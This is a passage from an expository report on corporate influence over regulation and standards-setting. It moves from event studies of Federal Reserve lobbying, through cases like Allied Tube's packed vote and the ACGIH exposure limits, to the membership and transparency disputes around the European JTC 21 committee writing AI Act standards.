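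Early drafts are rarely public, so Libgober used an event study, which measures how investors react to news by looking at share prices. If a new rule is better for a company than investors expected, the company's shares should rise when the rule comes out. He applied the method to the US Federal Reserve's Dodd-Frank rules in four steps.

1. He identified which companies had taken part. The Federal Reserve had told its staff to log every meeting with outsiders about these rules, and it published the logs. Libgober collected 904 of them, along with 7,709 comments, and picked out those involving publicly traded companies.
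2. He found the minute at which each rule became public, using the time stamp on the press release. Reporters with early copies could not publish before then. This worked for 52 proposed and 37 final rules.
3. He measured how far each company's share price moved over the next minutes and hours, and divided this by the amount it would normally move in that time. Without this adjustment, companies with volatile shares would dominate the results.
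4. He compared these companies with competitors that had not taken part. He then narrowed the comparison to the most similar competitors, judged by size, political spending, the number of lawyers among their directors and managers, and the number of analysts who followed them.

For example, suppose an agency publishes a proposed AI rule at 2 p.m. Halden, the invented developer from earlier sections, has met the agency's staff, and its shares normally move by about 0.1% in a minute. Over an hour, the ups and downs partly cancel out, so the normal move is 0.1% multiplied by the square root of 60, or about 0.77%. If Halden's shares rise 0.4% by 3 p.m., its score is 0.4 divided by 0.77, or 0.52. If its closest competitor, which did not meet the agency, has equally volatile shares that rise 0.2%, it scores 0.26. Halden's advantage is the difference, 0.26.

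Libgober found an advantage of about that size. From half an hour after a proposal came out, companies that had met with the Federal Reserve scored about 0.5 on average, while their closest competitors scored between 0.25 and 0.33. The difference was worth between $1.5 billion and $5 billion to the companies that had held meetings. Companies that had commented, by contrast, gained no more from the final rule than their closest competitors. They did better only than the much larger group of all competitors that had not commented.

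Libgober argues that meetings matter because they reach decision-makers while they can still choose. Comments tend to go first to junior lawyers, who summarise them for the people making the decisions. Dodd-Frank told the Federal Reserve to make sure the fees banks earn on debit card payments were reasonable, which left many options open. The staff settled on a price cap early and surveyed 131 banks about their costs. The official in charge attended more than half of the early meetings with outsiders, while the chairman, Ben Bernanke, attended one. Several board members disliked the idea of setting prices, and 11,000 comments arrived, most of them form letters. The final rule kept the cap but raised it from 12 cents to about 21 cents per payment.

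The comparison may also hide some of the value of comments. If Halden's comment wins a later deadline for every developer, its closest competitor benefits just as much, so the comparison shows no gain. The test was also harder for comments because Libgober measured their value when the final rule came out, months after investors had learned the main contents of the proposal.

He also checked that prices were responding to the content of the rules. He read 215 company comments and looked up what had happened to the first three requests in each. About three-quarters of the companies got at least part of one request. An hour after the final rule, those companies scored 0.13 on average, and companies whose requests had all failed scored −0.15.

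Even so, Libgober warns against concluding that the meetings caused the gains. Companies choose whether to seek a meeting, and those that do may differ from their competitors in ways his matching did not capture. He notes, for example, that the Federal Reserve exempted both PayPal, which lobbied on the debit card rule, and LevelUp, a smaller payment company that did not. Nobody knows whether it would have done so without PayPal's efforts. The results are also averages, and some companies that lobbied did worse than their competitors. Investors could have read many of the meeting logs before the rules came out, so it is also puzzling that prices did not already reflect the expected gains.

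### White House review and after

By the time the White House reviews a final rule, the agency has already dealt with the comments. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, used the White House's logs of its meetings with outside groups to study 1,526 final rules that it reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Groups lobbied on only 126 of them. For these 126, they used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much the text changed between the draft the agency sent to the White House and the published rule. Half of these rules changed by 11% or less, but some changed by more than 80%.

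Haeder and Yackee found that rules changed more when more groups lobbied. Each extra meeting attended only by industry groups was associated with about 2.3 percentage points more of the text changing. The estimate for meetings attended only by public interest groups was larger, at about 5 points, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The study therefore links industry lobbying to changes in rules, but it is weaker evidence that public interest lobbying has no such link.

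The percentage also doesn't show whether a change helped the lobbyists, but Haeder and Yackee describe individual cases in which it did. A drug industry group asked for more time before a ban took effect on an asthma medicine, and the final rule allowed an extra year. The union for judges who hear Social Security cases also benefited. After a meeting with the union, a permanent programme that would have taken away the judges' control over their schedules became a three-year trial. Haeder and Yackee describe the link between lobbying and changes to rules as an association that may not be causal, because a controversial rule may both attract lobbyists and need rewriting anyway.

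A rule can change after it is final. The EPA later revised about 70% of the air pollution rules that Wagner and colleagues studied, an average of about five times each and mostly without a comment period. About 13% of the revisions had titles such as "stay" or "exemption", which suggests that they helped companies. Lawsuits can also undo what other groups have won. Wagner and colleagues cite an example from Coglianese's research in which 267 individuals and groups commented on a rule about wood preservatives, but only three groups took part in the lawsuit that followed. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund did not take part, and the litigation undercut positions they had successfully argued for earlier.

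### Comments from nonprofits that companies fund

Officials often look to independent groups to check what companies tell them, and a nonprofit can seem independent. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2018) matched companies' charitable grants with comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016. A nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rules as a company soon after receiving a grant from it, and its comments were more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. When a company's recent grantees also commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comments.

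A company may simply give to groups that already agree with it. The grant could then pay for a comment the group wanted to write but could not afford, much as lobbyists help legislators who already share their views. The agency would still be misled if it counted the company's and the group's comments as independent. The third result concerns the agency's discussion of the rule, not its binding text.

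Bertrand and colleagues argue that policymakers may not know about these financial ties, since the grants are legal and hard to trace. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, a 2020 study by several of the same researchers, estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, about two and a half times what companies' political action committees give each year. Occasionally a tie becomes public. In 2015, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, the press revealed that Coca-Cola was funding a nonprofit that played down the role of diet in obesity, and the nonprofit closed.

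### Which AI decisions leave a record

Several important decisions about AI, including the executive orders of June and September 2026 and the industry accord, have gone through channels that leave less of a record than the rules in these studies did. No law requires the White House to publish a log of its talks with companies about an order or an accord. The public generally can't request a president's records until five years after the president leaves office.

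Companies must file quarterly lobbying reports that list the issues they raised, the agencies they contacted and the money they spent. They do not have to disclose which officials they met or what they asked for. A chief executive who occasionally calls the White House usually does not count as a lobbyist.

Rules on exports of advanced AI chips leave a little more public record of industry contact. They often skip the comment period, but the executive order on White House review still covers exports of civilian goods. If a company meets with OIRA while it is reviewing such a rule, the company's name should appear in OIRA's published list. Any earlier conversations with the Commerce Department, which writes the rules, need not appear in any public record. In Europe, developers also had private access to the people drafting the EU's code of practice.

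A researcher repeating Libgober's study for the 2026 orders would have the time of each announcement and the share prices of companies such as Google and Microsoft, but no list of who had met the officials beforehand.

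## Does membership of a standards committee change the standard?

A company that wants to change an American rule has to persuade an official, but on a standards committee its employees can write the text themselves, and in some bodies they can vote on it. This sometimes makes influence easier to detect than in rulemaking, because vote counts or minutes can show who did what.

### Packed votes

The clearest case concerns conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with members from industry, labour, insurance and government, revises the National Electrical Code every three years, and many American states and cities copy the code into law. In 1980 the code allowed steel conduit, and Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, asked the association to approve plastic as well. One of its expert panels agreed,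 which left the decision to a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting.

Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit. They included sales agents, staff from divisions that sold no electrical products, and a sales director's wife. The steel companies spent over $100,000 on their fees and expenses, and group leaders told them when to vote using walkie-talkies and hand signals. None of them spoke at the meeting. The proposal lost 394 to 390, according to the Supreme Court's 1988 opinion in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*.

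If all 230 recruits voted, plastic would have won by about 390 to 164 without them. Few other cases offer such direct evidence of influence, but it is less clear that the result was bad for the public. There was some scientific reason to fear that plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in high-rise fires, and the jury found that Allied had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. It also found that Allied had subverted the process without breaking any of the association's rules. It awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which American antitrust law triples. The association approved plastic for buildings of fewer than three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987.

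Allied argued that it had only lobbied, which antitrust law protects even when a company wants to hurt a competitor. Two dissenting judges agreed, since states adopted the code almost automatically and the companies could have made the same case to a legislature without antitrust liability. The majority replied that Allied had taken over the decision rather than just trying to persuade an independent decision-maker. The ruling still allowed companies to present accurate evidence to a standards body and argue for their position.

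Countries vote in ISO, so companies have to work through their national committees. This caused a dispute in 2007, when ISO and IEC considered Office Open XML, the file format of Microsoft Office. They had already approved a competing format, OpenDocument, which IBM and Sun Microsystems supported, and some governments wanted to store documents in an ISO-approved format. Microsoft's format went through a fast-track procedure, so national committees had only a few months to examine about 6,000 pages.

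The format failed its first vote in September 2007, when only 17 of the 32 participating countries that voted were in favour, well short of the two-thirds needed. Several countries had upgraded to participating status in the months before, and most of them voted yes. In Sweden, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee shortly before the committee voted yes. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support if they joined, and Microsoft called the offer a mistake. The Swedish standards institute annulled the result because one member had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained.

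After a week-long meeting in Geneva on about 1,000 distinct comments, enough countries changed their votes for the format to pass in 2008, with 24 of 32 in favour. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success. The effect of the lobbying is much harder to identify here than in the conduit case. IBM also lobbied national committees, but against the format, and some countries may have switched because Microsoft had accepted their corrections. The vote totals don't show which countries switched for that reason and which, if any, switched under pressure.

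### A letter about the boiler code

Companies can also benefit from how a committee interprets a standard it has already published. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes the boiler code, largely through volunteers from industry and government. Its codes are only advisory, but many federal regulations and state and local laws incorporate them, according to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982).

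In 1971, McDonnell & Miller was the leading manufacturer of low-water fuel cutoffs, which turn off a boiler's fuel before the boiler runs dry. Hydrolevel's new version, which included a time delay, was starting to win customers. According to Quimbee's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation*, a case summary for law students, a McDonnell & Miller vice president named John James was vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee for these devices. The chairman, T. R. Hardin, also had close ties to the company, according to Quimbee's summary of the earlier appeal.

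McDonnell & Miller asked ASME how the code applied to a cutoff with a time delay. Hardin treated the answer as an unofficial communication, which let him write it without consulting the rest of the subcommittee. The letter still went out on ASME stationery, signed by the secretary of its boiler code committee, and implied that such a device might be unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product did not meet the code. Hydrolevel sued. McDonnell & Miller settled, as did Hardin's employer, an insurance company. ASME fought the case to the Supreme Court, lost six to three, and eventually paid $4.75 million.

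The text of the code never changed, so a researcher comparing editions would have found no sign of influence. Hydrolevel learned of the letter only when a customer mentioned it.

### Company data behind workplace limits

These disputes became public because a competitor had a reason to complain. Workers who breathed chemicals on the job stood to lose from lenient limits, but they had no seat on the committee and usually no way to check its evidence.

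The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is a private organisation, despite its name. Since 1946 it has published threshold limit values, the concentrations of a chemical in the air that nearly all workers should be able to breathe day after day without harm. Soon after Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, almost all of its 1968 limits became federal law, and many other countries relied on them too.

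Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, read the published justification for each of the nearly 600 chemicals on the 1986 list of limits. They judged that unpublished information from companies had been important for 104 of the limits and was the only evidence for 15 of these, though they say other experts might produce a slightly different list. When they and the New Jersey health department tried to get the information, they found that most of it no longer existed in writing and that some had only ever been given by telephone.

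Theodore Torkelson, a toxicologist at Dow Chemical, and James Morgan, a scientist at DuPont, also joined the committee in the early 1970s. The minutes show that the committee gave them the main responsibility for limits on their own employers' products. Castleman and Ziem, in their 1994 article *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, counted more than 40 Dow products assigned to Torkelson.

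ACGIH argued in its defence that industry representatives were consultants without a formal vote and that the whole committee approved each limit. Castleman and Ziem reply that a typical meeting covered 20 to 30 chemicals and the members were unpaid, so most of them could not have checked what the person in charge of a chemical had left out.

Company scientists influenced the limit for vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, in both directions. In the mid-1960s, a scientist at the oil company Esso recommended cutting it from 500 parts per million (ppm) to 50, and Torkelson's published animal tests supported this. The committee proposed the cut. Its chairman, Herbert Stokinger, was then invited to meet 50 company representatives, who told him that 50 ppm might be too low. Torkelson suggested waiting for more experience, and the committee postponed the change. In 1971 it chose 200 ppm.

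In 1974 it emerged that workers exposed to vinyl chloride had died of a rare liver cancer. The government's safety regulator, OSHA, cut the legal limit to 1 ppm that year, and the industry met it and soon began growing again. The committee, on which Torkelson was now responsible for the chemical, did not lower its own limit until 1977, and then only to 5 ppm.

Companies sometimes knew that a limit was too high. ACGIH had set limits of 0.075 milligrams per cubic metre for two lead compounds that refiners added to petrol. In 1967 Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's leading medical expert, wrote to Stokinger privately that he would not expose workers to that much "for any reason whatever". He wanted ACGIH to withdraw both limits quietly, but the committee announced that it was considering lower ones. On 1 April 1968, a DuPont employee reported that workers exposed to even higher levels had nearly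 normal lead levels in their urine, and over the next two days the committee decided to raise both limits. Castleman and Ziem found no written version of the report.

The closest comparison to the same committee without its company scientists is another country's committee assessing the same chemical. Germany set a limit of 0.01 ppm for dimethyl sulfate in 1971, after animal studies had shown that it caused cancer and lung damage. Six years later ACGIH chose 0.1 ppm, ten times as much. Morgan was responsible for dimethyl sulfate on the ACGIH committee, and DuPont was the chemical's only American manufacturer. Germany also had a large manufacturer, BASF, so having a domestic producer doesn't explain the difference. But one chemical is weak evidence, and the comparison would be more informative if somebody had made it for every chemical on the list.

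Roach and Rappaport (1990) ran a broader test in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, using the studies of workers and volunteers that the committee itself had cited. In those studies, 17% of people exposed at or below the 1976 limits had suffered some ill effect, as had 14% of those exposed at or below the 1986 limits. Many of the groups were small, and the effects included irritated eyes as well as disease, but these rates were higher than the official promise to protect "nearly all workers" suggested.

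Roach and Rappaport also found that the limits tended to follow the exposure levels measured in the cited studies. In 1986, the measured levels statistically accounted for 61% of the variation in the limits. They concluded that the committee had been choosing levels that industry seemed able to achieve. This suggests a cause other than the company members. The committee had openly weighed health against cost since the 1940s, well before Dow or DuPont joined, and most of what anyone knew about exposure came from factories.

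Stokinger said that nobody had ever suffered serious health effects while exposure stayed at or below the limits. Roach and Rappaport asked why, in that case, the committee had kept lowering them. The knowledge argument is a better defence. Government scientists in the 1950s and 1960s had little access to factories, and universities depended on companies for money and field experience. Without company scientists, the committee might have had nothing to go on for many chemicals. But in 1969 Stokinger called the chemical industry's contribution of data on new substances "pathetic". In 1975 a retiring member, Hervey Elkins, complained that industry representatives often recommended limits much higher than the ones used in their own plants, so the committee had let the companies in without getting the information that would have justified it.

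ACGIH responded to the criticism by removing the unpublished company sources from its justifications. Castleman and Ziem objected in 1994 that ACGIH had kept the limits based on those sources. OSHA had adopted about 350 of the 1987 limits in a rule that a court overturned in 1992. ACGIH's *Operations Manual* (2021) now calls for limits based on peer-reviewed literature and a process "free of conflicts of interest".

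### The cigarette machine

Tobacco companies faced even less opposition on the ISO committee that standardised how laboratories measure the tar and nicotine in cigarettes. A machine draws smoke through a cigarette onto a filter pad, and the result depends on how hard it puffs. ISO's method takes a 35-millilitre puff once a minute and leaves open the tiny ventilation holes in the cigarette's filter. Air entering through these holes dilutes the smoke, so the machine records little tar. Smokers often cover the holes with their lips or fingers and take bigger puffs. For decades, companies sold cigarettes with low machine readings as "light", and many smokers believed these cigarettes were safer.

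Bialous and Yach, who both worked at the World Health Organization, studied internal tobacco industry documents that American lawsuits had made public. In *Whose standard is it, anyway?* (2001), they concluded that the industry, through a research organisation called CORESTA, had largely determined the evidence and methods that ISO's tobacco committee adopted. National standards bodies had the votes, but most of the people they sent came from the industry or depended on its research.

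Baker (2014), a scientist at British American Tobacco, accused the critics he was answering of relying on a few highly selective quotations. A journal reposted his reply, *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, online years later. Defenders of the test also say it was only meant to compare cigarettes under identical conditions, which any fixed method can do.

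The test's history limits how much of it can be blamed on ISO's committee. The US Federal Trade Commission, a government agency where companies had no vote, had adopted the same puff size and frequency for its official test in the 1960s, though it too had borrowed them from a tobacco company's laboratory. The committee's influence is easier to see in how long its method remained the only international one. Canada required companies to test under more intense conditions from 2000, but ISO did not publish an intense method until 2018.

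| | Standard ISO method | Intense ISO method |
|---|---|---|
| Puff volume | 35 ml | 55 ml |
| Time between puffs | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Smoke drawn per minute | 35 ml | 110 ml |
| Ventilation holes | Open | Blocked |

*Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products* describes the intense method, which draws about three times as much smoke per minute as the older one. The older method is still in use. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco* reports tests of Australian cigarettes under both the older method's settings and an intense regime.

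### Committees that improved safety

ASME's boiler code, which McDonnell & Miller exploited, is also a well-known case of industry engineers making people safer. Boilers exploded often in nineteenth-century America, and in 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts responded with detailed boiler rules, and other states began to write their own, so a boiler could be legal in one state and illegal in the next. This gave manufacturers a commercial reason to want a single code. ASME appointed a committee in 1911 and published its first boiler code a few years later.

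The committee's members had different interests. Manufacturers sold boilers, factory owners had them on their premises, and insurers paid when they blew up. States then wrote the code into law and inspectors enforced it. By the usual count, there were more than a thousand explosions a year around 1910. The number fell steeply over the following decades, even though boilers ran at much higher pressures.

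The code probably deserves much of the credit, but steel also improved, insurers inspected more boilers, and many small factories replaced steam engines with electric motors. Nobody can know how many boilers would have exploded under 48 separate state codes. The code also affected competition. Foreign manufacturers had been unable to get the stamp that showed their boilers met the code, and in 1970 the government sued ASME and the boiler inspectors' national board for conspiring to monopolise. The case ended in a 1972 judgment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's file on *U.S. v. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers Inc*.

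Ross Cheit, a political scientist, made a more systematic comparison in his 1990 book *Setting Safety Standards*. He chose four hazards for which both a private body and a federal agency had written standards, namely wood stoves, gas heaters, aircraft fires and grain elevator explosions. The private standards were not consistently weaker, as they should have been if companies controlled the private committees. Private committees often started earlier and revised their standards as they learned more, while agencies tended to act after a disaster and wrote rules that were harder to correct. Engineers on the private committees also cared about their professional reputations, and manufacturers worried about lawsuits if their products hurt someone.

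The private standard did worst on grain elevators, where the grain trade had a strong interest in avoiding a strict limit on dust. Four pairs are too few to show how often private standards are better, and most of the hazards Cheit studied cause visible accidents. Insurers and lawyers soon learn of a stove that sets fire to a house, but they may never learn of a solvent that causes cancer 20 years later, which could be why ACGIH's limits remained lenient for so long.

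### Measuring what members do

Histories show that membership can change a standard. A few researchers have tried to measure how large the effect usually is, mostly in computing and telecommunications, where the records are good.

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010) studies the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. Anyone can join its working groups, which decide by "rough consensus" as judged by the chair. Academics and government researchers dominated the early groups, but the share of participants from companies rose from about 50% in 1993 to more than 80% in 2001. Simcoe measured this share from the email addresses on each group's mailing list and called it the "suit-to-beard ratio".

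IETF standards were taking longer as the companies arrived, but that could have been because the technology was becoming more complicated. To check, Simcoe compared standards with the IETF's informational and experimental documents, which go through the same review. Companies have little reason to fight over these documents because nobody has to build products to match them. If complexity were the cause, both kinds of document should have slowed down equally.

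Simcoe found that for each extra percentage point of company participation, standards took about 7.8 days longer to finish, compared with documents outside the standards track. A 30-point rise would mean a delay of 234 days, or nearly eight months. His estimate falls to 5.4 days per point when he compares only documents from the same working group, and rises to 12.3 when he allows for authors moving controversial proposals off the standards track. The delay for a 30-point rise could therefore be anywhere from five months to a year. It was longest for standards close to the products that companies sell, such as applications, and shortest for basic protocols that were already settled.

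Proposals with academic or nonprofit authors waited a further three to six months. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to trade, since a company can give way in one group in return for support in another. The finding of a further delay is less reliable, because it was no longer statistically significant when he compared documents from the same group.

In Simcoe's model, committees sometimes do well to wait for better technology, and they wait too long only when members have rival products to protect and no cheap way to compensate the losers. The study measured how long standards took, not what they contained, so it can't show whether companies made internet standards better or worse. It does show that companies can slow down a body that doesn't hold formal votes. Delay benefits a company whose own product already dominates the market.

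In a 1990 study, Martin Weiss and Marvin Sirbu examined how committees choose between competing technologies. Companies that bought the technology had more weight than those that sold it. A technology was more likely to win if its supporters were larger companies or submitted more written contributions. Researchers studying comments on American rules similarly found that detailed submissions did better. But large companies may be good at picking the technology that would have won anyway, and they may write more when they expect to succeed.

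Aija Leiponen's 2008 study covers wireless standards, chiefly the work of 3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile phone networks. As Simcoe summarises it, a company's proposals did better if it was well placed in a network of alliances with other companies. Counting committee seats would miss this, since two companies with the same number of seats could have very different alliances. As with agency rules, some of the influence depends on conversations before the formal meeting. However, companies with good engineers might attract more allies, in which case the quality of their engineers would explain both the alliances and the successful proposals.

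### Which conditions went with distortion

The cases differ in who could object, who could see the evidence, and whether newcomers could decide the result.

| Case | Opponents with money at stake took part | Outsiders could check the evidence | Newcomers could swing the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace exposure limits | No | Often not | No |
| Cigarette testing | No | Partly | No |
| Letter on boiler cutoffs | No | Not at first | No |
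| Steel conduit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft's document format | Yes | Yes | Yes, in some countries |
| First boiler code | Yes | Mostly | No |

Where a single industry supplied the members and the data, distortion was quiet and lasted for years. The industry did not need to pack a meeting on vinyl chloride, because no opponents were there to vote. Where competitors took part, companies fought openly, and the losers complained to courts, appeals boards and newspapers. Plastic conduit won full approval within seven years of the packed vote, and Hydrolevel got compensation. Competition helped to expose misconduct in these cases, though it did not prevent it.

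The interests of opponents with money at stake only sometimes matched the public's. Boiler insurers' interests did, because they lost money when people died. Plastic manufacturers wanted to sell conduit and would have had no reason to mention toxic fumes. In setting exposure limits, trade unions were the companies' obvious opponents. Castleman and Ziem write that the committee made only occasional token efforts to include a union hygienist, who would have faced company scientists with vastly better resources.

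Private data is a separate issue from the balance of members. A union expert on the committee could have argued about vinyl chloride from published animal tests, but could not have challenged an unwritten telephone report about lead in workers' urine. In the format dispute, anyone could read the thousands of pages involved, and critics found hundreds of errors in them. AI committees could also be vulnerable to private data, since developers hold most of the test results.

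Open membership helps to prevent one industry from controlling a committee, but it also lets a company pack a vote with its supporters. Allied Tube needed only 230 people and about $100,000 to defeat Indian Head at the fire association, because everyone who turned up had a vote. The IETF is also open but has no formal vote to pack. In Simcoe's data, its openness to conflicting commercial interests led to delay instead.

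These patterns come from a handful of cases, most of them well known because something went wrong. The dissenting judges in *Allied Tube* counted more than 400 private bodies writing codes and standards in the United States. Suppose 300 of 400 such bodies have members from a single industry, 100 have mixed membership, and one in ten of each kind produces a distorted standard. Then 30 single-industry bodies and 10 mixed ones would produce distorted standards, even though the rate is the same for both.

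| | Single industry | Mixed membership |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies | 300 | 100 |
| With a distorted standard | 30 | 10 |
| Rate | 10% | 10% |

In this example, having opponents in a standards body makes no difference to whether it has a scandal. But a researcher who studied only the 40 scandals would find that 30 of them, or 75%, came from single-industry bodies, and might blame the lack of opponents. To avoid that mistake, the researcher would also have to study the 360 bodies where nothing went wrong.

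The cases of distortion that become public are also unrepresentative. Indian Head and Hydrolevel could afford to sue, and a court collected the evidence. The tobacco documents came out only because American states and smokers sued the companies over something much larger than a testing standard. A lenient limit on an obscure solvent might never lead to a lawsuit. The historical record therefore probably contains too many disputes between competitors and too few cases in which every company on the committee agreed.

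## Who writes the European standards for the AI Act

JTC 21, the European committee on AI, has more critics of industry among its members than the committees on exposure limits and cigarettes had, but outsiders can see little of its work. CEN and CENELEC set it up in June 2021. Two years later the Commission asked it for the standards that will give companies a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

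### What the committee has to write

The request concerns high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run a power grid. It covers ten subjects: risk management, training data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment, which is the check a developer must complete before selling a system. Developers of most high-risk systems will carry out that check themselves, so no outside inspector would make up for a weak standard. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which the code of practice covers.

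The Commission left ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, out of the work. According to *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, the Commission reportedly thought that American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand at ETSI.

Earlier harmonised standards dealt mostly with safety. For example, a laboratory can set fire to a toy and measure how fast the flame spreads. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, which are much harder to test. Article 9 requires developers to reduce a system's remaining risk to an "acceptable" level. Suppose hiring software shortlists 30% of the men who apply and 26% of the women. A standard can specify how to measure that gap, but somebody still has to decide whether four points is acceptable, and the answer may depend on the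 job. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in the standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could complete every step in a standard and still cause harm.

Davis and Schmidt think the European committee has one advantage over ISO, because EU law on fundamental rights settles some questions that the rest of the world disagrees on. They also warn that people use AI in so many ways that a standard could easily be too vague to help developers or too rigid to fit every use. The specification on bias that the committee had already adopted from ISO avoids the hardest questions.

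The European Commission will assess the finished standards against a checklist. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests, and avoid interpreting the law. A standard on bias probably can't do all three. If it sets a limit on the acceptable gap between groups, it interprets the law, and if it doesn't, it leaves the choice to the developer.

### Counting the members

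CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and under their code of conduct, members are not to reveal who else took part or whom they represent. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added people named in others' posts and a few from conference biographies, for a total of 143.

| Who they worked for | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
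| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the committee. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, but most of these firms had only one person on it. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

The Commission put the membership at more than 200, so the list was missing at least 57 people. If there were exactly 200 members, the industry share could be anywhere from 39% (if none of the missing 57 worked for a company or consultancy) to 68% (if all of them did). A consultant looking for clients has more reason than a civil servant to advertise membership online, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports it. It also could not confirm every claim of membership.

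A count of members also doesn't show who does the work. An official on one national AI committee told the group that about 20 people there followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. The 55% understates industry's role if those five mostly come from large companies, but it could overstate it if they include the campaigners, whom the group describes as very active in the working groups.

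The European Commission has given two different answers on whether industry has the majority among the experts. In January 2025, it accepted in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry did, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later, it told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It based the second answer on a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had sent to members in March 2025. The results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, so the public cannot check how many members replied.

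The two counts may both be right if the questionnaire let self-employed consultants describe themselves as independent. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies because consultants don't have to say who pays them. In its own count, 62% of people did not work directly for a company. The disagreement would then be about whom the consultants represent, which can't be determined from either count.

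### The groups the EU pays to take part

EU law requires the standards bodies to let four kinds of stakeholder take part, and the Commission funds one organisation to represent each: ANEC for consumers, ECOS for environmental groups, ETUC for trade unions, and Small Business Standards (SBS) for small firms.

| Organisation | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|
| SBS | €1.65 million | Chairs the working group on risk and quality management |
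| ANEC | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| ETUC | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

The grants pay for work on all European standards, of which AI is a small part. ETUC has to cover everything from machinery to office chairs with enough money to employ perhaps four or five people. One person from a non-profit said it had taken nine months to get access to the committee's documents.

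None of the four can vote. At a CEN-CENELEC (2026) event in January, ETUC said that its right to submit an opinion had "limited teeth" and that it rarely used that right. It could try to win votes through the national bodies instead, but it does not have an expert for each of the 34 member countries.

Votes matter less in the working groups, which decide by consensus. SBS chairs the working group that writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, so a funded organisation holds one of the most useful positions on the committee. But SBS represents businesses, and a small software company may want an undemanding standard as much as a large company does. Groups without this status also take part, including 5Rights, which works on children's rights, and Equinet, a network of national equality bodies.

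Industry has a stronger position in the national committees that decide how countries vote. Some of these committees publish their membership, so their figures are more reliable than the count for JTC 21. Companies held more than half of the seats on the French AI committee, and civil society held 4%. Two of the 89 members of the British committee came from civil society, and 30 of the 52 listed members of the Dutch committee came from industry.

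A multinational can have staff in several national delegations. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries making much the same point in a meeting, when in fact "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, had seen an expert from one country defend a comment by a colleague who worked for the same company in another country. Microsoft staff regularly led at least three national delegations. The head of a delegation must present the position that the national committee agreed, but usually has a good deal of say in reaching it.

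### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to treat the committee more like its own expert groups. That would mean publishing members' affiliations, making consultants name their clients, and releasing minutes and working documents.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* contains 13 questions for the Commission. One concerns the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with EU Court of Justice rulings that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor the work on them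 in detail.

In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted the duty to monitor. Seven of its officials observed the committee's work, and about a dozen had reviewed every draft a year earlier. The Commission would also assess the final standards itself, although it had often used outside consultants for other products.

The Commission resisted most of the demands for transparency. In 2024 the Court had ruled that the public must have access to harmonised standards, but the Commission argued that this applies only once it has cited a standard in the Official Journal. It said that drafts and minutes are not yet law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished documents. It could not publish the experts' affiliations because it didn't have them. The internal platform shows only which national body appointed each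 expert.

The Commission also argued that the conflict-of-interest rules for its expert groups would bar AI developers from the committee and deprive it of their expertise. This is a good reason to let people with an interest in the outcome take part, but a weak reason not to disclose who employs them. The commercial argument is also a better reason to withhold drafts, which people might read instead of buying the standard, than to withhold a list of names.

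Anjinho was not yet satisfied, and in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter dated 30 April, she pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require releasing minutes and participant lists. She asked for a meeting between her staff and the Commission's.

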